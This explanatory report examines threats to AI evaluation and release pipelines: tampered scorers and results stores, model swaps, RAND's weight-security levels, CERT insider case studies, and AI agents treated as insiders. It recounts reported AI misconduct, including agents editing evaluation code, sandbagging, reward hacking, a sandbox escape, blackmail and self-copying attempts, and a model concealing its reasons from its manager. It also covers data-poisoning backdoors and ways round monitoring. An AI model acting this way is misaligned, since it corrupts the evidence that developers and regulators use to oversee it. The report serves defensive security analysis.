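# Insider and Outsider Threats to AI Evaluation and Release Infrastructure

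## What evaluation and release infrastructure is, and who could tamper with it

Evaluation and release infrastructure is the set of systems an AI developer uses to test a model, store the tested version and control who may use it. Many of the tests check whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Most of the infrastructure is ordinary software: scripts, databases, file stores and configuration files. Like all software, it has bugs, and anyone who has or steals the right access can change it. Tampering means making such a change without authorization, and it can lead to anything from a wrong test score to the release of a model that differs from the one tested.

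### From checkpoint to release

The path begins with a checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Everyone further along relies on the checkpoint having come from a known training procedure run on known data. Engineers usually check a file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that a hash authenticates a file but doesn't show how it was made. With much conventional software, an independent party can rebuild the program from its source code and compare fingerprints. This doesn't work for a trained model, because tiny variations in arithmetic compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure yield different weights. The developer's own log is therefore the only authoritative provenance, meaning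 a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was made. Someone who controlled the training environment could give a corrupted model a valid record.

The developer then loads the checkpoint into an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its test tasks, runs its actions and collects the results. If the tasks involve running code or using tools, this usually happens in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. People who read the results assume that the harness loaded the right checkpoint, set the intended tasks and gave the model the tools and time specified in the test plan. They also assume that the sandbox contained the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and compromised the production systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

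A scorer is the part of the harness that decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. Some scorers compare an answer with a stored solution, and others ask a second AI model for a verdict. A scorer can record a false success even if no one has tampered with it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic scorers to the same 2,160 test episodes and compared their verdicts with human labels. The scorers erred in different but consistent directions, so they were not interchangeable.

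The verdicts go into a results store, which somebody uses to write the evaluation report. The store's entries must be unaltered, and none can be missing, because even accurate entries will mislead readers if someone has removed the runs that went badly. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) observe in *AI Sandboxes* that an experiment can confine every action a model takes and still leave a selectively edited record.

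After evaluating a model, the company decides whether to release it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to four steps before putting a model on the market, according to the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, determine whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also provides for considering outside research, expert consultation and experience with models already in use alongside test scores. The chair of the safety committee at OpenAI's nonprofit testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays of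 models, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

The people deciding whether to release a model rely on the evaluation report and on the rule they apply to it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the choice of benchmarks and thresholds is itself a configuration artifact, so somebody could edit it too.

An approved model goes into a model registry, which records, versions and distributes models within a company or to the public. People who take a model from the registry expect the version that passed the tests. Even an honest developer has to work to ensure this, because outside testers often see an earlier version than the final one. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists an early snapshot for the UK AI Security Institute and a pre-deployment snapshot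 for Apollo Research. Anthropic compared the testers' initial findings with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final versions. Developers also compress and convert models for everyday use, which can change a model's numerical behaviour without changing its name.

Deployment controls are the approvals, access rules, system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message), filters and off-switches that govern a model in use. Users and regulators rely on these controls being on and being the same ones the developer assessed. Someone can change them without touching the model. For example, a routing rule can send users' requests to a different version, and a filter can block or rewrite answers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent verify that the running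 model matches the authorised checkpoint.

### Theft and falsification

Security engineers conventionally protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. *Data Integrity*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access. For data in particular, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority in storage, during processing or in transit.

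Stealing a copy of a model's weights breaches confidentiality. The original model is unchanged and its test results remain accurate, but the thief can run the copy without the developer's filters or supervision. Falsifying test results breaches integrity, even if no secrets are leaked. The developer may then unknowingly release a dangerous model to all its customers, with safeguards set for a weaker model. An attack on availability stops the tests from running, which matters most when the release date is fixed.

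Protections against theft only partly protect against tampering. Encrypting the weights and tracking every copy makes theft much harder, but does very little to stop an engineer who has permission to write to the results store from altering results. Public work has nonetheless focused more on theft. The research organisation RAND drew up a framework of security levels for protecting weights, and Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent for integrity. Most of the specific measures for unreleased models in the European Commission's code address copying and access, although the code also covers sabotage. The same intruder could attempt both theft and tampering, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists manipulating an evaluation alongside stealing the model among its threats.

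### Four kinds of actor

An insider is a person or AI agent with authorised access to an organisation's systems. The Commission's code also defines insider threats broadly, covering senior management, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models, as well as accidental leaks. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice. AI agents count as insiders because of the access that companies give them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that AI systems vary in trustworthiness, as people do, and that hostile states, criminals or malign colleagues could subvert them.

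An outsider has no authorised access and must first find a way in. The code's reference case for non-state outsiders is a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. States can spend far more. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI integrity and largely discount criminals, who would earn more from ransomware or from selling stolen weights. These are judgements about motive, and they could be wrong if an attacker had a large enough financial stake in a particular release.

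In a supply-chain attack, an attacker uses a compromised supplier to get in through software, data or services that the target already trusts. That supplier may also be a victim, unaware that its product carries something harmful. AI systems rely on a lot of outside software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that AI systems commonly use and found that together the projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and draw in 11,508 packages. A digital signature on a product gives limited protection because, as Singh and colleagues note, a component may be malicious before it is signed.

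The fourth actor is the model under test, which already has access because the harness gives it tasks and often tools. According to Singh and colleagues, such a model might maximise its score, hide unsafe behaviour, misuse tools or escape its constraints. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents could edit the evaluation code and frequently manipulated the evaluator without following a scripted attack. The company might also use the same model as a coding agent, which would make the model an insider in that role.

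These categories describe routes of access more than motives, and a single operation can use several. For example, a state might recruit an employee. An outsider who uses an employee's stolen password will look like that employee in the access logs.

### What tampering is not

Cawthra and colleagues rightly list "honest mistakes" alongside malicious insiders as threats to data integrity, since the damage can look the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go stale, reports that a mismatch between two components of its 3,700-line harness had silently recorded every script failure as a success. Errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. The Commission's code calls for companies to budget for engineers who inspect results for bugs and refusals that artificially lower estimates of a model's abilities.

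A developer can also mislead without altering anything, by choosing which tests to report. One frontier lab tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the top scorer. Shivalika Singh and colleagues documented the case in 2025, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites it as a sign that benchmark results need better protection. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that do research, which puts editing the scorer, forging a finding and reporting the best of many runs in separate categories of cheating.

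A model can also answer strategically without tampering with the infrastructure. For example, it may detect a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The harness, scorer and store still work properly and record failures that really happened, so access logs will not reveal the sandbagging. The code's remedy is better elicitation, meaning technical work to draw out a model's full ability, but this would not fix an edited database. Reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, is tampering if the model rewrites the scorer, but not if it only uses a loophole in the task.

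### Six records out of two hundred

Changing a few recorded results can be enough to alter a release decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 200 dangerous tasks (25%). A model solves 54, but the results store lists six of those successes as failures, so the recorded total is 48 and the rule does not trigger the safeguards.

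| | Solved | Failed | Score | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 146 | 27% | Required |
| What the report shows | 48 | 152 | 24% | Not required |

Six records, 3% of the total, reversed the decision only because the true score was close to the threshold. If the model had solved 80 tasks, the same six errors would have lowered its score from 40% to 37% without changing the decision.

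The cause could be a bug or an attack. A scorer that mishandles one answer format could produce this result, and so could an employee eager to ship, an intruder, a doctored software package or the model itself. The score would be 24% in every case, so investigators could not use it to identify the cause. They might not even suspect a problem, because a gap of this size could arise by chance between two correctly scored runs. If the 200 tasks behave like independent draws, the standard error of a 27% score is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 200), or about three percentage points. Rescoring the saved transcripts would establish that six verdicts were wrong. To learn why, investigators would need the scorer's change history and the store's access logs, and they would have to trust that nobody had altered those records.

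Real decisions should be somewhat harder to flip, because they draw on more than one number. Singh and colleagues offer a way to reason about this. They grade the evidence for a claim along several dimensions, such as coverage and containment, and cap the claim at its weakest necessary dimension. If *e*(*d*) is the grade that dimension *d* deserves and *ê*(*d*) the grade that a reader infers from a corrupted record, false assurance requires

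min *ê*(*d*) > min *e*(*d*),

with both minima taken over every dimension relevant to the claim. Inflating one strong dimension achieves nothing; the corruption has to lift the weakest. The invented rule has a single score to corrupt. A developer that also consults outside experts gives a false score less power, provided that the experts are not working from the same results store.

### The kinds of evidence

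Whether anyone could tamper with these systems, whether anyone has, and whether protections would stop them are separate questions, and the public evidence is stronger on some than on others. Expert threat analyses can cover attacks that nobody has seen yet, but their probabilities are opinions. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, call insider attacks "moderately likely" based on access, motive and legal deterrents, not a count of cases. Incident records describe actual events, but only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. A quietly falsified score is unlikely to be noticed or disclosed, so a short list of cases is weak evidence of safety.

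Researchers can directly measure public registries and open-source harnesses, but not the private systems that the leading developers depend on. They can also run experiments, such as planting a change to see whether tests catch it or giving a model the chance to interfere. These experiments show what is possible with the access the researchers granted, but not how often it would happen inside a company.

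Developers' own disclosures are the most direct evidence about these systems, but outsiders can seldom check them. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an external evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark's integrity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority and notes a gap between the auditing systems that are technically possible and those in place.

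## What expert threat analyses say

RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights* to help companies and governments agree on what it takes to protect a frontier model from theft. The report covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not integrity. It is still relevant here because someone who wants to falsify a test result usually has to get into the same company by the same routes as someone who wants to steal weights.

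### How RAND built its threat model

The researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six came from government national security work and six from the wider security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies. Only two specialised in insider threats.

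From the interviews and published literature, the researchers compiled a list of attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. A technique usually made the list because someone had used it successfully in the real world. It could also qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that nobody had made public. The researchers ended up with 38 vectors in nine categories:

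- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers recruiting, pressuring or planting people

The experts then rated each technique's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for attackers of different strengths. The researchers circulated draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. If an expert called an attack infeasible but a documented case showed otherwise, the researchers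 relied on the documented case.

Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with commonplace security. Success means directly advancing the theft of weights. The score combines the chance that the targeted weakness exists, the attacker's ability to use it and the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and risk.

### Attacker capacities and security levels

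RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation, and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

| Capacity | Rough equivalent | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
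| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with decades of infrastructure, for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

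A system at SL3 can likely thwart an OC3 attacker, and so on up the scale, but the claim is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. To build the levels, the researchers identified the attack each protective measure counters and placed the measure in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for that attack. They then adjusted the results with the experts, partly to add redundancy. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach.

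RAND's threat models first include insiders at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 without an insider-threat programme. At SL3, RAND groups employees and criminal syndicates in one category, OC3, because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures needed overlap only partly. The reference case for outsiders in the European Commission's code closely resembles the syndicate half of OC3.

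The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed more about supply chains, physical access and human intelligence than about ordinary hacking. They also differed widely on the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed too about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

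### What the study of algorithmic insights adds

In July 2026, a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to examine how a company could protect the techniques and design know-how that make its AI systems better or cheaper. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. They count 38 as inherited from the earlier report and six as new, though the two reports' tables do not match line by line. Most of the new vectors involve watching, overhearing or questioning people, since an employee can reveal an idea in conversation but not a file of model weights.

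Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. The researchers also held eight follow-up interviews. Participants answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts disagreed rather than that they all considered the attack moderately feasible.

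The experts thought even OC1 amateurs could feasibly use several techniques, mainly because these depend on the defender's mistakes. Attacks through the software supply chain scored highly at every capacity level. Participants worried most about human intelligence operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's internal AI tools can become a route of attack, for example when a coding assistant with broad access shows users material they don't have permission to see.

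The main defence in these analyses is compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, systems and information so that no single breach exposes everything. It becomes expensive at the higher levels. The participants agreed that strong measures were necessary and would be costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the disruption. Experts with backgrounds in intelligence mostly considered advanced physical security essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money.

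### From theft to tampering

Most of the routes into a company that the two RAND studies describe would also work for an attacker who wants to change a test score or swap a checkpoint, though neither study covers that goal. Stolen credentials, unauthorised code, a compromised supplier or a recruited employee can let an attacker alter files as well as copy them. RAND's warning that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another also applies, because the attacker needs only one way in.

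RAND's feasibility scores describe attackers who want model weights and will take risks to get them. The scores don't apply to attempts to influence a release decision, where attackers would have other motives and might target less protected machines. RAND also left out training data poisoning because it seldom helps someone steal weights, but specialists in integrity consider it a leading threat.

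RAND advises authorising few people to access model weights, and having them work through an interface that makes copying difficult. This is practical because most staff only need to run the model. Write access to evaluation systems is harder to restrict, since engineers keep revising the harness and every test run adds to the results store. A developer could know exactly who can read the weights without knowing who can write to that store, and some of the people who can write to it may have no access to the weights.

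Tampering may also involve very little data. RAND expects the weights of a frontier model to fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot, and its SL4 benchmark includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave. Those limits would not prevent someone from altering the six records in the earlier example, because the records need never leave the company's network. In size, a falsified score is more like an algorithmic insight than a weights file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose two measures for their fourth level that are well suited to detecting tampering. Mandatory holidays and job rotation give other staff a chance to notice what the usual operator has been doing, and reproducible builds let engineers check that a program matches its source code.

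Checking is more valuable against tampering than against theft. A thief has succeeded as soon as the copy is out, even if the company discovers the theft later. Someone who falsifies a result needs it to go unnoticed at least until the company relies on it, and the harm can grow for as long as it stays hidden. The company still holds the altered record, so finding it before the release decision can prevent the harm altogether. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparisons of systems with a trusted baseline configuration. These should work well for scorers and deployment settings, which ought to change only with approval, but they are less useful for a results store, where new records are normal.

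Compartmentalisation could help or hurt, because it reduces both the number of people who can alter a system and the number who understand it well enough to notice an alteration. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing up knowledge of how a company filters its training data, but they acknowledge that this gives more power to the few people who know the whole process.

Some newer work treats insider and outsider threats together. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report to regulators on the risk of employees or contractors misusing, stealing or maliciously modifying internal models. It also notes that leading developers have admitted they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

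### Sabotage, subversion and four lines of defence

Banerjee and Aarne come closest to a threat model for integrity, although they focus more on corrupted models than on corrupted tests. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion could mean a consistent political bias or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Its most advanced form would be a secret loyalty, where the model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger.

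Some threat analysts expect ordinary tests to reveal sabotage and consistent bias fairly easily, but a backdoor can stay dormant throughout testing. They regard secret loyalties as the worst long-term threat, and wrote that models lacked the awareness and agency to have such loyalties but might soon acquire both.

The main route of attack that expert threat analyses describe is poisoned training data. Outsiders can plant material in public sources and hope that a developer collects it, but most of the data for later training is private, so reaching it requires inside access. In a 2025 case the analyses cite, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

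They worry less about direct edits to weights, because a damaged model stands out against saved checkpoints and records of its performance during training. This comparison is reliable only if nobody has altered those records. They do worry about a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved checkpoint with a compromised one. Of the attacks in their paper, this one bears most directly on release infrastructure. They recommend signing checkpoints at each stage of development, running an independent check before deployment, and repeating the hash comparison while the model serves users. Hash comparison doesn't work during training because the weights change constantly.

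Banerjee and Aarne propose four lines of defence and consider all of them underdeveloped:

- **Infrastructure security** restricts and records changes to weights, training data and the software that filters the data. It can slow engineers down, and a complete record of training would take up enormous storage.
- **Data auditing** looks for poisoned material and traces where data came from. It has to work on trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.
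- **Model auditing** examines the trained model, either through its behaviour or by analysing its weights. They expect behavioural tests alone to miss backdoors, while analysing the weights is expensive and attackers may adapt to it.
- **AI control** assumes that a compromised model may get through, and relies on monitoring and restrictions while the model is in use.

A calculation in their paper shows why filtering data is so difficult. Anthropic researchers had planted a backdoor using 250 documents, or roughly 287,000 tokens. If an attack needs *k* poisoned tokens to survive and a filter removes a fraction *r* of them, the attacker must supply

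*k* / (1 − *r*).

With a filter that catches 99.9%, that comes to 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the filter never discards good data, but real filters do.

These defences protect evaluation systems unevenly. Infrastructure security could protect the harness, the scorer and the results store, but Banerjee and Aarne focus on weights, training data and filters. Model auditing assumes that test results are genuine. If the scorer or the results store is corrupted, an audit that relies on it may clear a compromised model.

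### The case for treating AI agents as insiders

Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as a threat actor in their own right, alongside states, human insiders and terrorist organisations. Other researchers argue that any organisation giving an AI agent serious access should manage it as an insider. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents hold access similar to that of staff.
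2. An agent may act against its employer because its goals differ from the intended ones, because someone manipulates it or because someone misuses it.
3. Defences against outsiders do not restrain authorised users.
4. Organisations should therefore apply insider-risk measures to AI agents.

AI models already have wide access to sensitive systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, describes AI models running on classified US military networks. More than 1.3 million people have used the military's GenAI.mil platform, and agents that staff build there may work with the defence department's most sensitive unclassified data. AI companies use models to write code, and many also want them to automate research.

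It is less clear how much access an agent needs. A company could give it a narrow interface and grant permissions one task at a time, which an agent would tolerate better than an employee would. But an agent expected to do an engineer's whole job will need much of the same access, and every restriction may leave it waiting for a human. Giving agents staff-like access is therefore a choice, and companies are under commercial pressure to grant it.

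The evidence that agents may act against an employer varies by cause. For misalignment, Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, lied or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They caution that models may not behave this way at work just because they did in controlled, adversarial tests, though they also mention occasional anomalies in real use. A model with no bad goals can still be manipulated. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer note in *I'm Sorry Dave* that this could happen before or after an organisation deploys the system.

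Misuse is the easiest of the three to overlook. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) with official UK guidance on insider risk. The safety case assumed that the AI was misaligned, but did not consider that it might influence employees or help a malign person gain access. Any one of these causes is enough for the argument, so a reader who doubts that models have hidden goals can still accept it.

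Companies guard against customers and engineers in different ways. A customer gets a small set of permitted actions, and software enforces the same limits on everyone. An engineer needs permission to change the software itself, so the company relies on colleagues to review code, approve sensitive commands and look into odd behaviour. A firewall or password won't stop an agent that already has permission to edit the scorer. Agents may combine the hard parts of both problems, with access as broad as an engineer's and numbers closer to those of customers, while the reviewers are human and slow.

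Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. This is an overstatement, and their argument does not depend on it. Their more modest practical advice is to test agents in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and keep controls that limit the damage if an agent gets past the tests and monitoring. They also point out that most US rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so the rules may not cover models.

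### Where the comparison breaks down

Employers check a candidate's identity, criminal record and work history, but Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system. They suggest rough substitutes, such as treating a model's published documentation as a CV or keeping official records of past misconduct. These substitutes are weak, but vetting humans is also weak, since most known insiders became active after they had been vetted and had joined. Organisations also rely on monitoring, confidential reporting and good governance, which apply much better to AI. A model's lack of a personal history to vet is a reason to rely on these measures more heavily.

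The copies of a model may fail together, which is a more serious problem. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* puts possible collusion among copies first among the differences between human spies and scheming models. Copies don't have to collude to cause trouble, because they share the same blind spots. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a bad change with probability *p*, and that their errors have correlation *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is

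*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes, two independent reviewers both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, and with perfect correlation they both miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule requiring two approvals loses value when both come from the same model. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, which should help if those models don't share too many weaknesses. Misconduct also has to be handled differently. If one engineer out of a hundred misbehaves, a company can dismiss that person, but if one copy of a model misbehaves, the company has reason to distrust every copy.

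In the model's favour, developers can test it far more than an employer can test an employee or job applicant. As Martin and Mercer observe, models do not tire and automated tests are fast. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour under those conditions is below about 3/*n*, or one in a thousand after 3,000 trials.

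*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a type of agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment. It calls the comparison with human insiders "precise" and argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. That conclusion is true by definition, so it doesn't show how many such agents exist or how many other faults testing would catch. A more practical difficulty is that companies may use agents to write and maintain their evaluation software. An agent's good test record is weaker evidence if the same agent could edit the scorer.

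Finally, a model that pursues its task too hard may not have betrayed anyone. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and extend the definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". In one of their examples, a model in an experiment traded on an inside tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. They note that this need not have been deliberate deceit in the human sense, since the model had a goal of making money and management's disapproval had no bearing on it. Similarly, an agent that rewrites a failing test because it was told to make every test pass has damaged the evidence without turning against its employer.

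Pistillo and colleagues avoid the problem by using US government definitions under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". These definitions are the better choice for protecting evaluations, since a false score misleads people whatever the motive behind it. Motive does affect the remedy, because clearer instructions and narrower permissions may be enough for an overeager agent, while a model that conceals its aims needs closer monitoring and possibly replacement. The word "insider" is more useful for describing an agent's access than for explaining its behaviour.

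### Possibilities without frequencies

All these analyses rest on expert judgement, and agreement among them is weaker support than it may seem. The two RAND studies share a framework and two authors, Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley, so the second extends the first rather than independently checking it. Their panels were small, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers, for whom public evidence is thinnest. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of state attacks they knew about had never been disclosed by victims or governments. If so, the public record understates the danger, but readers cannot examine the cases behind the experts' opinions. There is even less evidence about AI insiders. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base "flimsy" for humans and machines alike, and most of the AI cases they could list in 2025 were experiments.

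Even a perfect panel could not say how often tampering happens. RAND's scores concern the success of a single operation, so a frequency would also require the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% after twenty attempts. A five-point feasibility score does not give *p*, and none of these studies estimates *n*, the number of attempts, for attacks on evaluation or release systems. The studies can still help a developer decide which vulnerabilities to secure.

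## Human insiders: research and known cases at AI companies

Unlike expert ratings of what an insider could do, case studies start with insiders whom an employer or a court has already identified, and trace their motives, the warning signs and the missed chances to stop them. The main studies predate large language models and draw on cases from banks, manufacturers, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. AI companies need these studies mostly because their own public record of insider cases is short.

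### The CERT sabotage cases

In 2002, the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began a joint study of about 150 incidents in which insiders had attacked or misused computer systems. The incidents took place between 1996 and 2002 at American organisations in critical sectors such as banking, energy and defence. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covered the 49 cases in which the insider mainly wanted to harm the organisation or a particular person. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) then modelled 30 of those cases in detail, chosen because their files were complete enough.

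In one case, a laid-off developer got back into his former employer's network and changed 4,000 pricing records. This is close to tampering with stored evaluation results, because the records were still there but wrong. The company had investigated an earlier intrusion by the same man and failed to identify him. The damage was more visible at a defence manufacturer, where code planted by a system administrator deleted the only remaining copy of the production software after the company dismissed him. The company put the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

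Moore and colleagues report these patterns:

| Finding about the insiders | Share | Cases studied |
|---|---|---|
| Held a technical job | 86% | 49 |
| Received administrator or other privileged access when hired | 90% | 49 |
| Wanted revenge | 84% | 49 |
| Attacked after a dismissal, dispute, demotion or similar event at work | 92% | 49 |
| Had already left the organisation | 59% | 49 |
| Had no authorised access at the time of the attack | 57% | 49 |
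| Had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand | 97% | 30 |
| Took preparatory technical steps that the employer missed | 87% | 30 |
| Exploited weak access controls | 93% | 30 |

More than half of these attackers no longer had authorised access when they struck, so they were technically outsiders, though they knew the systems well. Companies could presumably have stopped some of them by properly closing the attackers' accounts on the day they left. Moore and colleagues also list the ability to put unchecked code into a live system as an access weakness, which is relevant to the Grok cases below.

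Losses ranged from $500 to tens of millions of dollars, and three-quarters of the organisations suffered some disruption to their operations. The researchers say that they learned much more about what organisations should not do than about what they should do, and that nobody can generalise from such case comparisons "with any degree of confidence".

### How a case gets into the files

Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations, so their sample includes only incidents that somebody noticed, traced to an insider and reported to the authorities or the press. Employers often don't report incidents because the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is thin or they fear bad publicity. They also may not know who was responsible. In a 2004 survey that the researchers cite, 30% of respondents could not say whether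 insiders or outsiders were behind their organisation's incidents.

This filter favours noisy sabotage over quiet falsification. Suppose insiders commit 100 noisy acts, such as wiping a server, and 100 quiet ones, such as altering a few records. If employers trace half of the noisy acts and 2% of the quiet ones, the files will hold 50 noisy cases and two quiet ones. A reader would conclude that insiders hardly ever falsify records, even though half of the acts were falsification. These numbers are invented, but real case files very likely understate falsification too.

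The choice of cases also shaped the finding about revenge. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, and put some of those in a separate report on banking, so it is not surprising that most of the remaining insiders wanted revenge. These resentful former administrators are a poor guide to someone who falsifies a safety test. That person might want to help the company rather than harm it, for example by meeting a launch date or beating a rival, or might want to protect a bonus.

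### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article from 2015 in the journal *Studies in Intelligence*, set out a model of how an employee becomes dangerous. It has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

1. The person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules, trouble getting along with others or ties to hostile groups.
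2. Stress at home, at work or over money puts pressure on that weakness.
3. The person behaves in ways that worry colleagues, for example by breaking security rules or picking fights.
4. The organisation ignores the behaviour or handles it badly.

Most people with some of these characteristics never harm their employer, and very few have all of them. Support from a manager can also take someone off the path. The fourth element is the most useful part of the model because it is the one an employer controls. Shaw and Sellers describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he attacked its systems, and after his capture he said he did it because security staff had humiliated him.

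The evidence for the model comes from many studies of different crimes, including espionage and shootings, so it has no single sample size. One study of 24 convicted American spies found that 20 had difficulties with alcohol. In another, on attacks in the financial sector, someone else knew about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems, but this is too high if they mean the CERT cases, in which only 59% of insiders were former employees of any kind. A later summary of the model, published by the British security research centre CREST, adds the steps insiders take to carry out their acts.

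The larger weakness is that the studies look only at offenders. They can show how many saboteurs quarrelled with colleagues, but not how many people who quarrel with colleagues become saboteurs, which is what a security team needs to know. Shaw and Sellers suggest giving employees points for each risk factor and comparing their totals with known cases, but they concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

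### Why most alerts are wrong

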